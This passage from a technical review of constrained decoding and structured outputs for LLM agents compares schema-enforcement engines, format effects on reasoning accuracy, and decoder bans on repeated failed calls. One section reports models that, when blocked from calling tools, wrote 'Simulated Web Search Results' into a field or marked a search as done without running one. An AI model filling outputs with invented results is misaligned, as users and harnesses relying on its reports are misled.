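OpenAI's service used its own model and the other rows used Llama-3.2-1B, so the last row isn't directly comparable. The service's numbers are low because it rejected many schemas, accepting only 13% of those with 30 to 100 fields. Its compliance rate was at least 92% in every group. Outlines did worse on the larger schemas than using no engine, mainly because it ran past a 40-second limit.

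Engines also differ in how they handle schema features they don't support. On an official test suite covering 45 groups of features, Guidance refused to compile at least one schema in each of 25 groups and let invalid output through in only one. XGrammar refused schemas in three groups and let invalid output through in 38. A developer notices a rejected schema at once but has to check the output to find a loosely enforced one. Moskal and Nori, who developed the related engine llguidance, co-wrote the benchmark. All the engines have probably changed since January 2025.

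Structured output services still don't accept every schema. In *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026), the service for Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected 4.5% of the simplest schemas and 91% of the most complex. Most agents should see fewer rejections, since tool definitions tend to be simple.

### Small models with and without enforcement

Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks each, including calling tools and extracting data from receipts. Eight of the 70 outputs broke their schema without enforcement, and none did when either of two constrained decoding engines enforced it.

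Some of the repaired outputs also became correct. Two models had written the prices on a receipt as text, such as "4.98" in quotation marks, and when the mask forced them to write numbers, the numbers were right. Another task required a web search followed by an email. Qwen3-0.6B wrote only the search, with or without enforcement, and the schema allowed this because it required at least one call. A schema that required two calls would have forced a second one, but that call might still have been useless. Under enforcement, Llama-3.2-1B wrote both calls, but the whole text of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." Chavan's scoring gave this full marks because it checked only that the required arguments were present.

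*When Correct Isn't Usable* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favorable result for constrained decoding. Three models answered 1,319 arithmetic word problems in JSON, and an answer counted only if it was correct and valid.

| Method | Llama 3.1-8B | Gemma 2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt that asks for JSON | 44% | 0% | 74% |
| Constrained decoding, no system prompt | 52% | 15% | 33% |
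| Constrained decoding with a short prompt | 20% | 23% | 47% |
| Optimized prompt | 84% | 87% | 86% |

To optimize the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the model's failures and rewrote the instructions over several rounds. This clearly worked, but the comparison is unfair to constrained decoding, because the prompts in both constrained conditions didn't describe the format that the answers had to fit. Galeone and colleagues also didn't combine the optimized prompt with constrained decoding, the obvious choice for a developer who has both.

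Gemma scored 0% because it put every answer inside a Markdown code fence, a pair of markers that chat programs use to display code, and the parser couldn't read it. The optimized prompt told Gemma to leave out the fence. However, a parser that ignored the fence found correct answers in 88.4% of the same fenced outputs, slightly more than the optimized prompt achieved. GPT-4o also fenced its answers, and ignoring the fence worked as well (95.7%) as the optimized prompt (95.2%), so a few lines of code would have solved the problem for both models.

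### How often large models break schemas without enforcement

Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, tested nine OpenAI and Anthropic models in August 2026 with the schema only in the prompt. Each model answered questions in three stages, each with its own schema that limited text length and set a pattern for identifiers. When an output failed, the software returned the error message and let the model try again up to three times.

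| Model | Attempts that broke the schema | Most common failure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (three versions) | 3.5% to 5.3% | identifier doesn't fit the pattern |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.9% | text too long |
| GPT-4o mini | 13.6% | identifier doesn't fit the pattern |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.7% | text too long |
| GPT-4o | 16.0% | returned the schema in place of an answer |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 21.4% | code fence |
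| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.1% | code fence |

Newer models aren't consistently better at keeping the format, since Claude Sonnet 5 used code fences and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. Constrained decoding would prevent the fences, but 52% of the fenced outputs still broke the schema after Verma removed the fence, usually because a text was too long. Anthropic's constrained decoding doesn't enforce limits on text length, so it wouldn't have prevented these length failures or 10 of the 13 failures by Claude Opus 4.8.

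Retrying fixed most format failures, and 948 of 973 runs finished all three stages. Claude Haiku 4.5 accounted for 24 of the 25 that didn't. In each of these 24, the model's first attempt had both a code fence and an overlong text, but the error message reported only unreadable JSON. The prompt had stated the length limit from the start, but the model had used one or two of its retries before an error message mentioned the overlong text.

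On other tasks, the best models rarely break the format. In *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a benchmark about laboratory procedures, Claude Opus 5 and the three GPT-5.6 models gave no misformatted answers in 1,490 attempts each, while Kimi K3 misformatted 4.2% of its answers and GLM 5.2 misformatted 12.1%. In *ScrapeGraphAI-100k*, 98.8% of GPT-5.6's outputs matched their schemas with strict enforcement turned off. Neither test included GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

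### Valid calls with the wrong content

Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, had Qwen2.5-1.5B turn 200 requests for meetings into calls to a calendar tool. All the calls were valid whether the schema was only in the prompt or the decoder enforced it, but the share that were correct fell from 91.5% with the prompt alone to 48.0% with enforcement. Nearly all the additional errors were in the length of the meeting. When asked for a 30-minute meeting with Leo, for example, the model got the date, time, attendee and topic right but set the duration to 180 minutes, and a calendar would accept that call without an error.

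This is an extreme case from one small model, but it shows why the share of valid outputs is a poor measure of success. A valid call can also be incomplete, even if every value in it is correct. In *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026), some valid calls failed because the model left out arguments that the task needed but the schema treated as optional.

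A model can also call a tool when it shouldn't call any. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, gave three Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters 200 requests that one of ten tools could handle and 200 that none could, in English and Korean. When a mask allowed only the ten tool names and the word "None", the models chose the right tool more often than in free writing in all six combinations of model and language. But they correctly answered "None" less often in four of the six, by up to 29.5 percentage points, and the other two showed no clear improvement.

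Some of that loss came from taking away the room to explain that free writing gave the models, rather than from the mask. For the smallest model in Korean, limiting the answer to one line lowered the score by 20.0 points, and adding the mask then raised it by 19.5. The mask helped mostly by making answers readable. Of the 698 cases in which it turned a wrong answer into a correct "None", 545 had contained no readable answer before.

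*Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) reports a similar trade-off. Restricting the tool names raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy in choosing tools from 49.5% to 78.1% on one benchmark. On another, it lowered Qwen2.5-3B's reliability score from 83.6% to 60.9%, probably because the model called tools when none was suitable.

### Valid output that never ends

In Willison's *OpenAI: Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, Ted Sanders of OpenAI describes failures under enforcement as "rarer but more catastrophic". In such a failure, the model can keep writing permitted text without closing the object. The developer may wait a minute for it to reach the token limit, then pay for the useless tokens. Sanders still recommended enforcement in 99% of cases, but suggested that developers with a very tricky schema might prefer frequent but quick failures.

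This failure is common in some models. In *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (2026), a model with 32 billion parameters had to label medical terms in 433 sentences under a JSON schema. For 334 of them, it wrote blank space until it reached the output limit. JSON allows any number of spaces and line breaks between its symbols, so the mask never ruled out another one. If the mask forbids the model's most probable token, a space may be the most probable one left, and each space probably makes the next more likely, much as Xu and colleagues found with repeated sentences. Changing the grammar to forbid optional spaces solved the problem.

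The endless nesting that Dang and colleagues described has the same effect. In *Stay Within Your Bounds* (2026), raising the limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens hardly increased the share of valid outputs, because decoders could keep opening new objects. Unfinished answers may also explain why constrained decoding raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to only 92.2% across six open models in *The Format Tax* (2026). In *TruncProof*, Kato and Tarashima (2026) propose a decoder that, like Dang and colleagues' stricter mask, makes the model close the JSON before it reaches the token limit. This guarantees that the harness can read the output, but the output may still lack content it needed.

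### A response schema that blocks tool calls

Developers often want an agent to use tools and then give its final answer in a fixed format. Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, found that asking for both at once can stop the agent from using tools. They tested six open models with 20 to 397 billion parameters on a request that required a web search. Every model called its tools in every trial when given tools alone, but none ever did when a schema for the final answer was also active. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini called its tools in both conditions.

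In the software that served the Qwen models, enforcing the schema blocked tool calls. These models begin a tool call with a special tag that starts with an angle bracket, but the schema requires the answer to start with a brace, so the mask that enforces the schema blocks the tag. Stronger instructions, a setting that requires a tool call, and further training made no difference, because the mask blocks the tag regardless of how likely the model is to write it.

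The models filled in the schema anyway. One wrote "Simulated Web Search Results" in the field for the buyer's background, and others marked a search as necessary in a field but didn't run one. A harness that checks only the format would accept all of these answers.

Each model had only five trials per condition on the main request, but it doesn't take many trials to show that a token is blocked, and more than 200 further requests to one Qwen model gave the same result. It is less clear how many other systems have the problem, since that depends on how the serving software combines tools and schemas. The fix was to let the model use its tools without a schema, then call it once more with the schema and without the tools. This restored tool calls in every trial and kept the final answers valid, but required an extra model call.

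### What enforcement is worth to an agent

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) checks whether a model calls the right function with the right arguments. Li and colleagues, who built XGrammar-2, used it to compare four Llama models with and without enforcement:

| Model | Valid calls, without → with | Correct calls, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22% → 100% | 6% → 33% |
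| Llama-3.2-3B | 41% → 100% | 33% → 78% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% → 100% | 59% → 81% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 52% → 100% | 46% → 86% |

These are large gains, and a simple equation shows when to expect them:

gain in correct calls = (share of calls repaired × share of those that are correct) − share of calls that enforcement makes wrong

For Llama-3.1-70B, enforcement repaired 48% of the calls. The share of correct calls rose by 41 points, so if enforcement left the other calls unchanged, about 85% of the repaired calls were correct. In Ray's calendar test, there was nothing to repair, so enforcement could only make the results worse.

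Newer measurements show smaller gains. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), enforcement made 15.5% more of Qwen3-8B's calls valid but only 5.5% more correct, so roughly a third of the repairs produced a correct call. The Llama and Mistral models in that test already wrote valid calls every time, so enforcement didn't help them. The contrast with the Llama models in the table suggests the benefit depends heavily on the prompt and the call format. For a model like GPT-5.6, whose outputs are already 98.8% valid, the gain in validity can't exceed 1.2 points.

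All of this concerns single calls. In an agent, a malformed call usually leads to an error message and another attempt, so the agent loses a step rather than failing the task. Sometimes it loses many more, as when Granite left off the same brace 20 times in one of Roig's runs. For a strong model, enforcement probably helps mainly by saving a few steps and preventing the occasional run like that one.

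No published study seems to compare complete multi-step tasks with and without enforcement. In *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, Sigdel and Baral (2026) ran an agent on simulated software-engineering tasks, but they varied how the documentation described the tools, not what the decoder allowed. Schema-based descriptions reduced badly formed requests but not misguided ones. The agent completed no tasks with either kind of description, so the experiment can't show an effect on success.

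For the office agent, suppose the harness enforces a schema for every tool and requires a call at every step:

| What the agent might do | With enforcement |
|---|---|
| Write "I will look up Dana Bergmann's address now" | impossible |
| Put the call in a code fence, or end it without the final brace | impossible, unless it reaches the token limit |
| Call `read_calendar`, which doesn't exist | impossible, but it may call `read_file` instead |
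| Search for "Dana" without the surname | still possible |
| Repeat that search after the error | still possible |
| Send Dana Bergmann the agenda for Wednesday | still possible |

The change in the third row may make things worse. A call to `read_calendar` returns an error, so the agent can detect the problem, while `read_file` may return an old agenda that the agent then sends.

Requiring a call at every step would also prevent this agent from finishing or asking the user which agenda to send, because the loop normally ends when the model replies without calling a tool. The developer would have to add tools for both, and Lee's results suggest that a small model might still call another tool when it should stop.

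## Whether enforcing a format makes answers worse

In Ray's calendar test, every call was valid under enforcement, but about half were wrong. Since 2024, researchers have disagreed about whether such losses come from the constrained decoder, the prompt that asks for the format, or the way the answers were scored.

### The 2024 dispute

In *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), Tam, Wu and colleagues asked models the same questions but required answers in different formats. The questions included grade-school math problems and a task that asked for the last letters of four names, joined together. The table shows the share of correct answers when models answered in ordinary text, when the prompt asked for JSON with named fields, and when the models used JSON mode, the providers' setting for valid JSON.

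| Model | Math: text | JSON prompt | JSON mode | Letters: text | JSON prompt | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77% | 49% | 30% | 57% | 25% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89% | 89% | 48% | 65% | 77% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75% | 49% | 65% | 70% | 28% | 8% |

Tam and colleagues concluded that format restrictions harm reasoning, and that stricter ones generally harm it more. In classification, however, Gemini picked the right disease from a list of 49 in 42% of cases when answering in ordinary text and 85% in JSON mode, probably because the format limited it to the permitted answers.

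The paper's own data contain a simpler explanation for some of the worst results. In JSON mode, GPT-3.5 always put the `answer` field before the `reason` field. Because a model generates text in order, it gave its answer before writing any reasoning.

The company .txt, which makes software for constrained decoding, replied in November 2024. In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt pointed out that the text and JSON-mode prompts were not equivalent. The text prompt described the form of the answer, but a JSON-mode prompt for the letter puzzle gave only the instruction "You must use the tool", without mentioning JSON, the fields or what the tool was.

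Kurt reran the three reasoning tasks on Llama 3 8B with a prompt that showed the fields and a worked example, and with a schema that put the reasoning first. Accuracy was higher with enforcement than without it on all three tasks: 78% against 77% on math, 77% against 73% on the letters task, and 44% against 41% on a puzzle about swapped objects.

Measured accuracy also depended on the method used to find the answer in each reply. Tam and colleagues had used a second language model, which gave an accuracy of 57% for one set of recorded Llama replies to the letter puzzle. On the same replies, a strict search pattern gave 35% and a more flexible set of patterns gave 61%.

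The reruns are too limited to prove Kurt's conclusion that enforcement improves answers. They used only one model, and the letter test had 150 questions, so a gain of four points is six questions. But they do show that the collapse to 8% wasn't an unavoidable result of enforcing JSON. Tam and colleagues' own test of OpenAI's schema enforcement supports this. GPT-4o mini scored 92% on math with enforcement and 95% in free text, and on the letter test it scored 86% with enforcement and 83% in free text.

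The losses in the "JSON prompt" columns are harder to dismiss. No decoder enforced the format there, so the losses came from the request itself. Asking GPT-3.5 for JSON without naming any fields lowered its math score by about one point, while naming them lowered it by more than 25. Results also varied widely across nine wordings of the same request, with a standard deviation of 12 points for GPT-3.5.

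### When the format leaves no room to work

In theory, formats that permit only an answer can make answers worse. A language model runs the same number of layers for each token, however hard the question is. To do a longer calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. If the format permits only a short answer from a fixed list, the model can't do more steps in sequence for a harder problem.

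Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025) made this precise in *CRANE*. According to the summary in *The Format Tax*, a model restricted to a finite set of outputs, with no reasoning tokens, can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, which are those that circuits of a fixed depth can solve. Tracking several objects through arbitrarily many swaps is thought to be outside this class.

The theorem concerns what happens as problems grow, so it doesn't predict how many points a model will lose on puzzles with four names. The same limit applies without a mask if a prompt forbids written reasoning and the model obeys. A schema with a free-text field for reasoning avoids the limit. Banerjee and colleagues addressed it by adding grammar rules that permit reasoning.

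*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) gives an example close to an agent's situation. GPT-4o mini solved 60% of a set of hard competition problems when it could reason in text. When the service required it to submit its answer through a tool call, it wrote only the arguments, with no working, and solved 10%. When the same tool was optional, the model solved 57%, mostly by answering without it.

### Why masking can't hurt an allowed answer

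Nguyen and colleagues prove that once the prompt and the model's reasoning are written and only the final answer remains, a mask that allows every token of the correct answer, Y*, can't make that answer less likely. By the masking formula given earlier, the mask divides the probability of sampling Y* by the product of the Z values, one for each step. No Z exceeds 1, so the probability can't fall, and it rises if the mask removes any token with a positive probability along the way.

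For example, suppose the correct answer is 28 and the scorer accepts only whole numbers. The model starts with "28" with probability 0.9 and with "27" otherwise. After "28", it stops two-thirds of the time and adds ".00" one-third of the time. Without a mask, it gives the correct answer in the accepted format with probability 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6. A mask that allows only whole numbers removes the ".00" and raises this probability to 0.6 / (1 × 2/3) = 0.9.

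The proof is correct, but several common situations fall outside it.

The result covers sampling, whereas Nguyen and colleagues ran their main tests with greedy decoding. Part of it still applies. If a greedy decoder would have written Y* without the constraint, each token of Y* already ranked first at its position and stays first when other tokens are removed. The predicted gain doesn't apply, because if a correct answer's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.3, greedy decoding still picks an allowed wrong answer that ranks above it.

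The proof also counts a correct answer in the wrong format as wrong. That makes sense if the harness can't read such an answer, but it makes enforcement look better than it would to a person reading the output. In Ray's arithmetic problems, small models prompted for JSON without enforcement gave the right answer 32.2% of the time, but only 3.3% of the time inside a valid object. Enforcement raised the share of right answers in valid objects to 5.3%, but cut the total share of right answers to the same 5.3%.

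The proof holds the reasoning fixed, but a mask applied from the first token also limits what reasoning the model can write. It may rule out a paragraph of reasoning that would have led to the right answer, which can lower the chance of reaching that answer.

Finally, the schema has to allow the correct answer. If the developer permits only whole numbers and the answer is 24.5, the mask gives 24.5 a probability of zero.

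### Three kinds of constraint

Nguyen and colleagues divide constraints by what they rule out. A format constraint fixes the structure, such as a JSON object with an `answer` field, but allows any text in the field. A validity constraint also rules out impossible answers, for instance by requiring exactly four letters in the puzzle with four names. The office agent's schema, which permits only names from the address book, would be a validity constraint. A reasoning constraint sets part of the working, and here it made the model begin with "Let's think step by step".

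They used eleven open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Ten of these solved the tasks, and the eleventh only extracted answers from other models' text. Each comparison kept the prompt and the required format the same and changed only the mask. These are the results on the letter puzzle when the model reasoned freely and then gave its answer in JSON:

| Model | No mask | Format constraint | Format and validity constraints |
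|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.6% | 53.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42.5% | 42.6% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.0% | 72.0% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 87.6% | 87.6% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 93.9% | 94.7% | 95.7% |

The format constraint changed almost nothing because these models nearly always produced readable JSON without it. The validity constraint helped all of them, by up to 17.4 percentage points for Llama.

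In most of the examples that Nguyen and colleagues print, the model's final answer doesn't match its reasoning. One model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a, then answered "oya". When it was required to give four letters, it answered "oyaa". Without the mask, another model wrote "H E N E"; the mask prevented the spaces. A line of code could have removed those spaces, but it couldn't have determined which letter was missing from "oya". The gain depends on knowing the answer's length in advance, which is easy in this puzzle but impossible for many real questions.

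Reasoning constraints gave mixed results. The fixed opening raised Qwen3.5-2B's math score from 74.9% to 77.4%. On a set of competition problems, Qwen3.5-4B's score fell from 62.2% to 55.6% with the same opening, while three other models' scores rose slightly. Scores on that set varied by several points between runs, so those changes are weak evidence of any effect.

The matched comparisons are persuasive about the final answer, but less so when the model has to reason inside the JSON. In that case, Llama 3 8B scored 0% on the letter puzzle without a mask and 2% with one, compared with 71% when it reasoned first. Nguyen and colleagues attribute gaps of this kind to the prompt. But in a longer version of the puzzle, where Llama also scored 0% without a mask, none of its unmasked JSON was readable, so the score doesn't show whether its answers were right. The evidence from SmolLM3-3B is clearer.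 In the longer puzzle, 98% of its unmasked outputs were valid JSON but none were correct, so the request for JSON must have caused the errors without any mask.

### Where enforcement seems to cost accuracy

Two other sets of measurements appear to contradict this. In Ray's main experiment, three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters answered 1,000 short problems. When the decoder enforced a schema that contained only an answer, the share of valid outputs rose from 61.5% to 100%, but the share of correct answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. One of the three models, SmolLM2-1.7B, improved. The share of answers that were both correct and usable fell from 12.0% to 11.0%, which could be due to chance.

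*Inference for Reasoning Models* separates the request from the enforcement on 200 grade-school math problems, with five runs per condition:

| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced | Cost of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% | 1.2 points |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% | 4.4 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% | 25.3 points |

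The result for gpt-oss-20b with enforcement is noisy. Enforced JSON still did better than free text for Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, so only the Llama result supports the idea that enforcement makes answers worse. The book nevertheless attributes the loss to the decoder rather than the request. *The Format Tax* concludes the opposite from six open models on harder problems. Of 72 combinations of model, task and format, 39 showed a significant change, and 36 of those showed it with the prompt alone. On average, the prompt lowered scores by 3.9 points and the mask lowered them by a further 1.6.

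Several things could explain the disagreement, and they don't apply equally to every study.

Mismatched prompts explain much of the 2024 result, and they may explain Ray's calendar test too. All 200 calls in that test were valid without enforcement. If the grammar allowed those same calls, a mask would have removed nothing the model picked, and the outputs should have been nearly identical. But accuracy nearly halved, so something else must have differed. The engine may have required a field order or spacing that the validity check didn't, or the prompts may not have matched. The prompt that Ray prints doesn't name fields such as `duration_minutes`, which a model could hardly guess correctly in all 200 calls.

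Truncation can produce a large false format effect. In the first run for *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Qwen3-8B got only 27.2% of the math problems right in free text because it was in thinking mode and reached the token limit before it answered. The apparent format effect was 27 points, and it disappeared once thinking was turned off. The table uses the corrected runs, so truncated thinking doesn't explain Llama's loss.

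A missing or misplaced reasoning field might explain Llama-3.1's 25-point loss. The book doesn't give its schema, so readers can't check whether the model had room to reason or had to answer first. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, the closely related Llama 3 8B scored 71.8% on grade-school math with an enforced schema that put reasoning first, about six points below its best result with free reasoning. The larger loss in the book suggests that its schema left little room for reasoning, or that Llama-3.1 had been writing out its reasoning before the JSON, which the mask then prevented.

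The masking itself can also lead a model to produce output it would rarely have chosen, as in the earlier example of `read_` and `list_`. The clearest case is GPT-5.4 nano in *The Format Tax*. On math problems, asking for XML lowered its score by 2.7 points, and enforcing the XML lowered it by 59.4. Under the mask, it filled the answer field with remarks about solving the problem instead of solving it. Enforcing JSON did no harm, and the older GPT-5 nano handled the same XML grammar well. *The Format Tax* suggests that the newer model's training covered JSON but didn't carry over to other grammars.

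The effect of asking for a format also depends on how hard the task is. When Qwen3-8B was asked for JSON, its score rose about 4 points on grade-school math in one study and fell about 9 on competition math in the other.

### When the instruction alone does harm

Asking for a format can make an answer worse even when no mask enforces it. Fan tested this on 100 competition problems, comparing a long JSON prompt with a control prompt that asked for the same analysis in ordinary prose.

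| Model | Short prompt | Detailed prose prompt | JSON prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Prompt length accounts for a small part of the loss and the format for the rest. Fan attributes the format's effect to limited capacity, meaning that a model working near its capacity can't solve the problem and manage the format at once. Claude Haiku 4.5's loss was largely due to its JSON running into the token limit, but GPT-4o mini lost just as much with four times the limit and no truncation. *The Format Tax* found no loss for Claude Haiku 4.5 with a schema of only two fields, so a long list of required fields may be more harmful than JSON itself.

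Better models can still lose some accuracy when a format is enforced. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on a harder set, though the difference was seven problems out of 133.

Instructions that should be easy to follow can also make answers worse. In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) took tasks that a model had already solved and added five constraints to each prompt, all describing features of the model's own correct answer, such as its length, a keyword or the method. The model could have met every constraint by repeating that answer. When the tasks were run again, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 91.4% of them on average, Qwen3-32B 81.1% and GPT-4.1 mini 76.3%. The drop was largest in programming, where GPT-4.1 mini solved only about half of the tasks it had solved before.

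Some of these failures would have happened anyway, since a model that solves a problem once may fail on a second attempt. As a control, Qi and colleagues reworded the math problems to the same length without adding constraints. Six models still solved 93% to 98% of them, compared with 87% to 91% when the constraints were added, so the constraints themselves accounted for a drop of about 3 to 8 points on math. Few of the constraints involved anything like JSON, but the result makes it less surprising that asking for a format can lower accuracy before the decoder enforces anything.

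### Reasoning first, formatting second

If much of the loss comes from making the model reason and format its answer at the same time, separating the two tasks should help. Developers commonly do this in three ways.

The simplest approach is a schema that puts the reasoning field first and the answer field last. The grammar has to enforce this order, or the model may answer first, as GPT-3.5 did. In a small test by Ray on four models, adding a short rationale to the schema raised accuracy from 26.8% to 36.5%.

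With two-step formatting, the model answers in ordinary text, and a second call converts that text to the required format. The second call can use a mask without affecting the reasoning, because the reasoning is already finished.

The third design does both in one response. In their earlier paper *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) let the model write freely until it produced a trigger token, after which the engine enforced the schema. In the later tests, the trigger was the token that normally ends a response. When the model produced that token, it had to write its answer as a JSON object instead of stopping.

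Nguyen and colleagues compared the three designs, with format and validity constraints in each:

| Model | Math: reasoning field | Math: two steps | Math: one response | Letters: reasoning field | Letters: two steps | Letters: one response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 71.8% | 77.1% | 77.8% | 2.0% | 71.3% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.4% | 74.8% | 75.8% | 9.8% | 68.9% | 65.2% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 77.1% | 82.4% | 82.8% | 0.2% | 62.4% | 63.4% |
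| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 90.1% | 91.4% | 79.6% | 73.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.9% | 92.6% | 93.9% | 88.9% | 91.6% | 92.8% |

A reasoning field worked nearly as well as free reasoning for the stronger models, and for Qwen3-8B it was the best design on the letter puzzle. It did not help three weaker models on that puzzle, which may be because they reasoned less. Qwen3-1.7B wrote about 73 tokens per puzzle with the reasoning field and 157 when it reasoned freely. In *The Format Tax*, 71% of structured answers were shorter than the same model's free answers, and correct answers were most likely to become wrong when their length changed most, whether they got shorter or longer.

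The other two designs did about equally well. Two-step formatting needs a second call and roughly doubles the token count, while the single response adds fewer than 15 tokens.

Two-step formatting also helped in other studies. For most of the models that Tam and colleagues tested, it matched free text almost exactly. In *The Format Tax*, it significantly improved results in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened them in two, with an average gain of 6.8 points. When Fan told models to reason in prose before writing JSON, Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 54% to 82%, compared with 89% without JSON. GPT-4o mini's rose from 37% to 57%, compared with 60% without JSON.

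Models with a thinking mode get much of this separation automatically, because they reason before the constrained part of the response begins. In *The Format Tax*, thinking raised scores in 43 of the 72 comparisons, by 9.2 points on average. It lowered scores in 11 and didn't help with writing tasks.

The office agent's rule to answer only with a JSON tool call is therefore risky if the model has no thinking mode. If a mask enforces the format from the first token, the agent has to choose a tool and its arguments without writing out any reasoning first. That may not matter for "Send Dana Bergmann the agenda for Thursday". But if the agent has to work out which of three meetings the user means, it could pick the wrong one and send a message about it in a valid tool call. The developer could add a short `reason` field before the `tool` field, or let the agent write freely before each call and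 enforce the schema only within the call. The second option relaxes the rule but, judging by the table, is safer for a small model.

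## Preventing repeated actions by decoder bans, run-time checks and training

An ordinary schema can't stop the office agent from searching for "Dana" twice, because it describes one output and contains nothing about earlier ones. To prevent the repeat, the decoder, the harness or the trained model has to use a record of past actions.

### Why grammars handle variety badly

Forbidding repeats is awkward even within a single output. Suppose a developer wants the agent to write a plan as a list of different actions chosen from n options. JSON Schema's `uniqueItems` keyword requires the items in a list to be different, but a request to Anthropic that uses it returns an error, because the only list rule Anthropic supports is a minimum of zero or one item.

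The rule can require many states when an engine compiles it into a finite-state machine. The machine needs a separate state for every set of used options, because unfinished plans that have used different sets differ in which options may come next. There are 2^n such sets for n options, so three options need 8 states and 20 need 1,048,576. Limiting plans to five actions reduces the 20-option case to about 6,200 states.

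Ordinary software can avoid this problem by keeping 20 yes-or-no entries, one per option, and updating them as the model writes. The number of states grows so large only because a grammar has to cover every possible history in advance. An agent's harness has a record of the actual history, so it can write a new rule at each step.

### Rebuilding the list of permitted actions

Suppose the office agent has found Dana's address and now needs Thursday's agenda. The schema for `read_file` lists the permitted values of its `path` field, and the harness removes a file from that list after the agent fails to read it.

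| Step | Permitted values of `path` | Agent's choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `agenda.md`, `agenda_thu.md`, `team_list.md` | `agenda.md` | Error: no permission to read this file |
| 2 | `agenda_thu.md`, `team_list.md` | `agenda_thu.md` | Text of Thursday's agenda |

At step 2, the agent can't repeat its failed call, however likely the transcript makes it. It also can't give up, because the mask forces it to choose one of the remaining files even if none is useful. The developer should therefore always include an option other than choosing a file, such as a tool for asking the user.

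The list has to contain whole calls, not just the values of one field. If a message to Dana fails because its text is too long, removing "Dana Bergmann" from the permitted recipients would also block a shorter message to her. But a list of whole calls quickly gets long. A calendar tool that takes one of 30 people and one of 20 dates has 600 possible calls.

Changing the schema's structure also delays the next response from Anthropic's service, which has to compile a new grammar. If the harness puts the list in the schema for the whole answer, each change also invalidates the prompt cache, the stored computation that saves the provider from processing the same conversation again, probably because the service adds its own description of the format to the system prompt, before the rest of the conversation. An agent with a long transcript would lose the savings that Codex gets by never changing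 its old input. Developers who run their own models can avoid much of the compilation delay with an engine such as XGrammar-2, which reuses the parts that two grammars share.

The method fails for free text because nobody can list every possible message, search query or Python function. The schema would instead have to permit any string except the ones that failed. A finite-state machine can express this rule easily, but Anthropic supports neither the JSON Schema keyword `not` nor the kind of search pattern that excludes a string.

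### Banning a failed call at the decoder

A developer who controls the decoder can exclude strings directly. Gumaan tested a decoder ban that works like this:

1. When an action fails, the harness adds its sequence of tokens to a list.
2. Before the decoder picks each token, the software compares the end of the text so far with every sequence on the list.
3. If the text ends with all but the last token of a banned sequence, the software sets the probability of that last token to zero.

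If the decoder instead masked the first token of the search for "Dana", it would block every tool call, including the corrected search, because every JSON call starts with a brace.

But waiting for the last token creates a different problem. Suppose the failed call ends with the tokens `Dana`, a closing quotation mark and a closing brace. The mistake happens when the decoder picks the quotation mark instead of "Bergmann", but the ban doesn't act until the brace. By then, the agent can only add something to the wrong call, such as a space or another field. If a strict schema allows neither, the decoder has no permitted token left. An engine that combined the ban with the schema could avoid this by allowing a token only if it can still lead to a valid call that isn't banned. It would block the quotation mark and leave "Bergmann" available.

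Gumaan tested the ban with Qwen2.5-0.5B on the same 24 tasks used for the other harnesses. The table repeats the results for the standard transcript and for replacing the failed call with a description.

| Harness | Failed actions that exactly repeat an earlier failure | Runs that end in a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transcript | 31% | 29% | 42% |
| Decoder ban | 8% | 12% | 42% |
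| Description of the failure | 16% | 8% | 33% |
| Description and ban | 7% | 4% | 33% |

In the paired comparison, the ban reduced exact repeats by 23 points (95% interval 10 to 38), so the effect is clear even with so few tasks. The ban added almost no generated tokens (69 per run, against 67 without it), and the agent solved exactly the same tasks either way.

Three of the 24 runs still contained repeats despite the ban. All the repeated actions were strings that the harness couldn't parse, such as a call with an unbalanced parenthesis. Repeats are counted by comparing text, but the ban compares tokens, so it can miss a repeat that the model writes with different tokens. It can also miss an action that reaches the token limit and ends before the token that the ban would have blocked.

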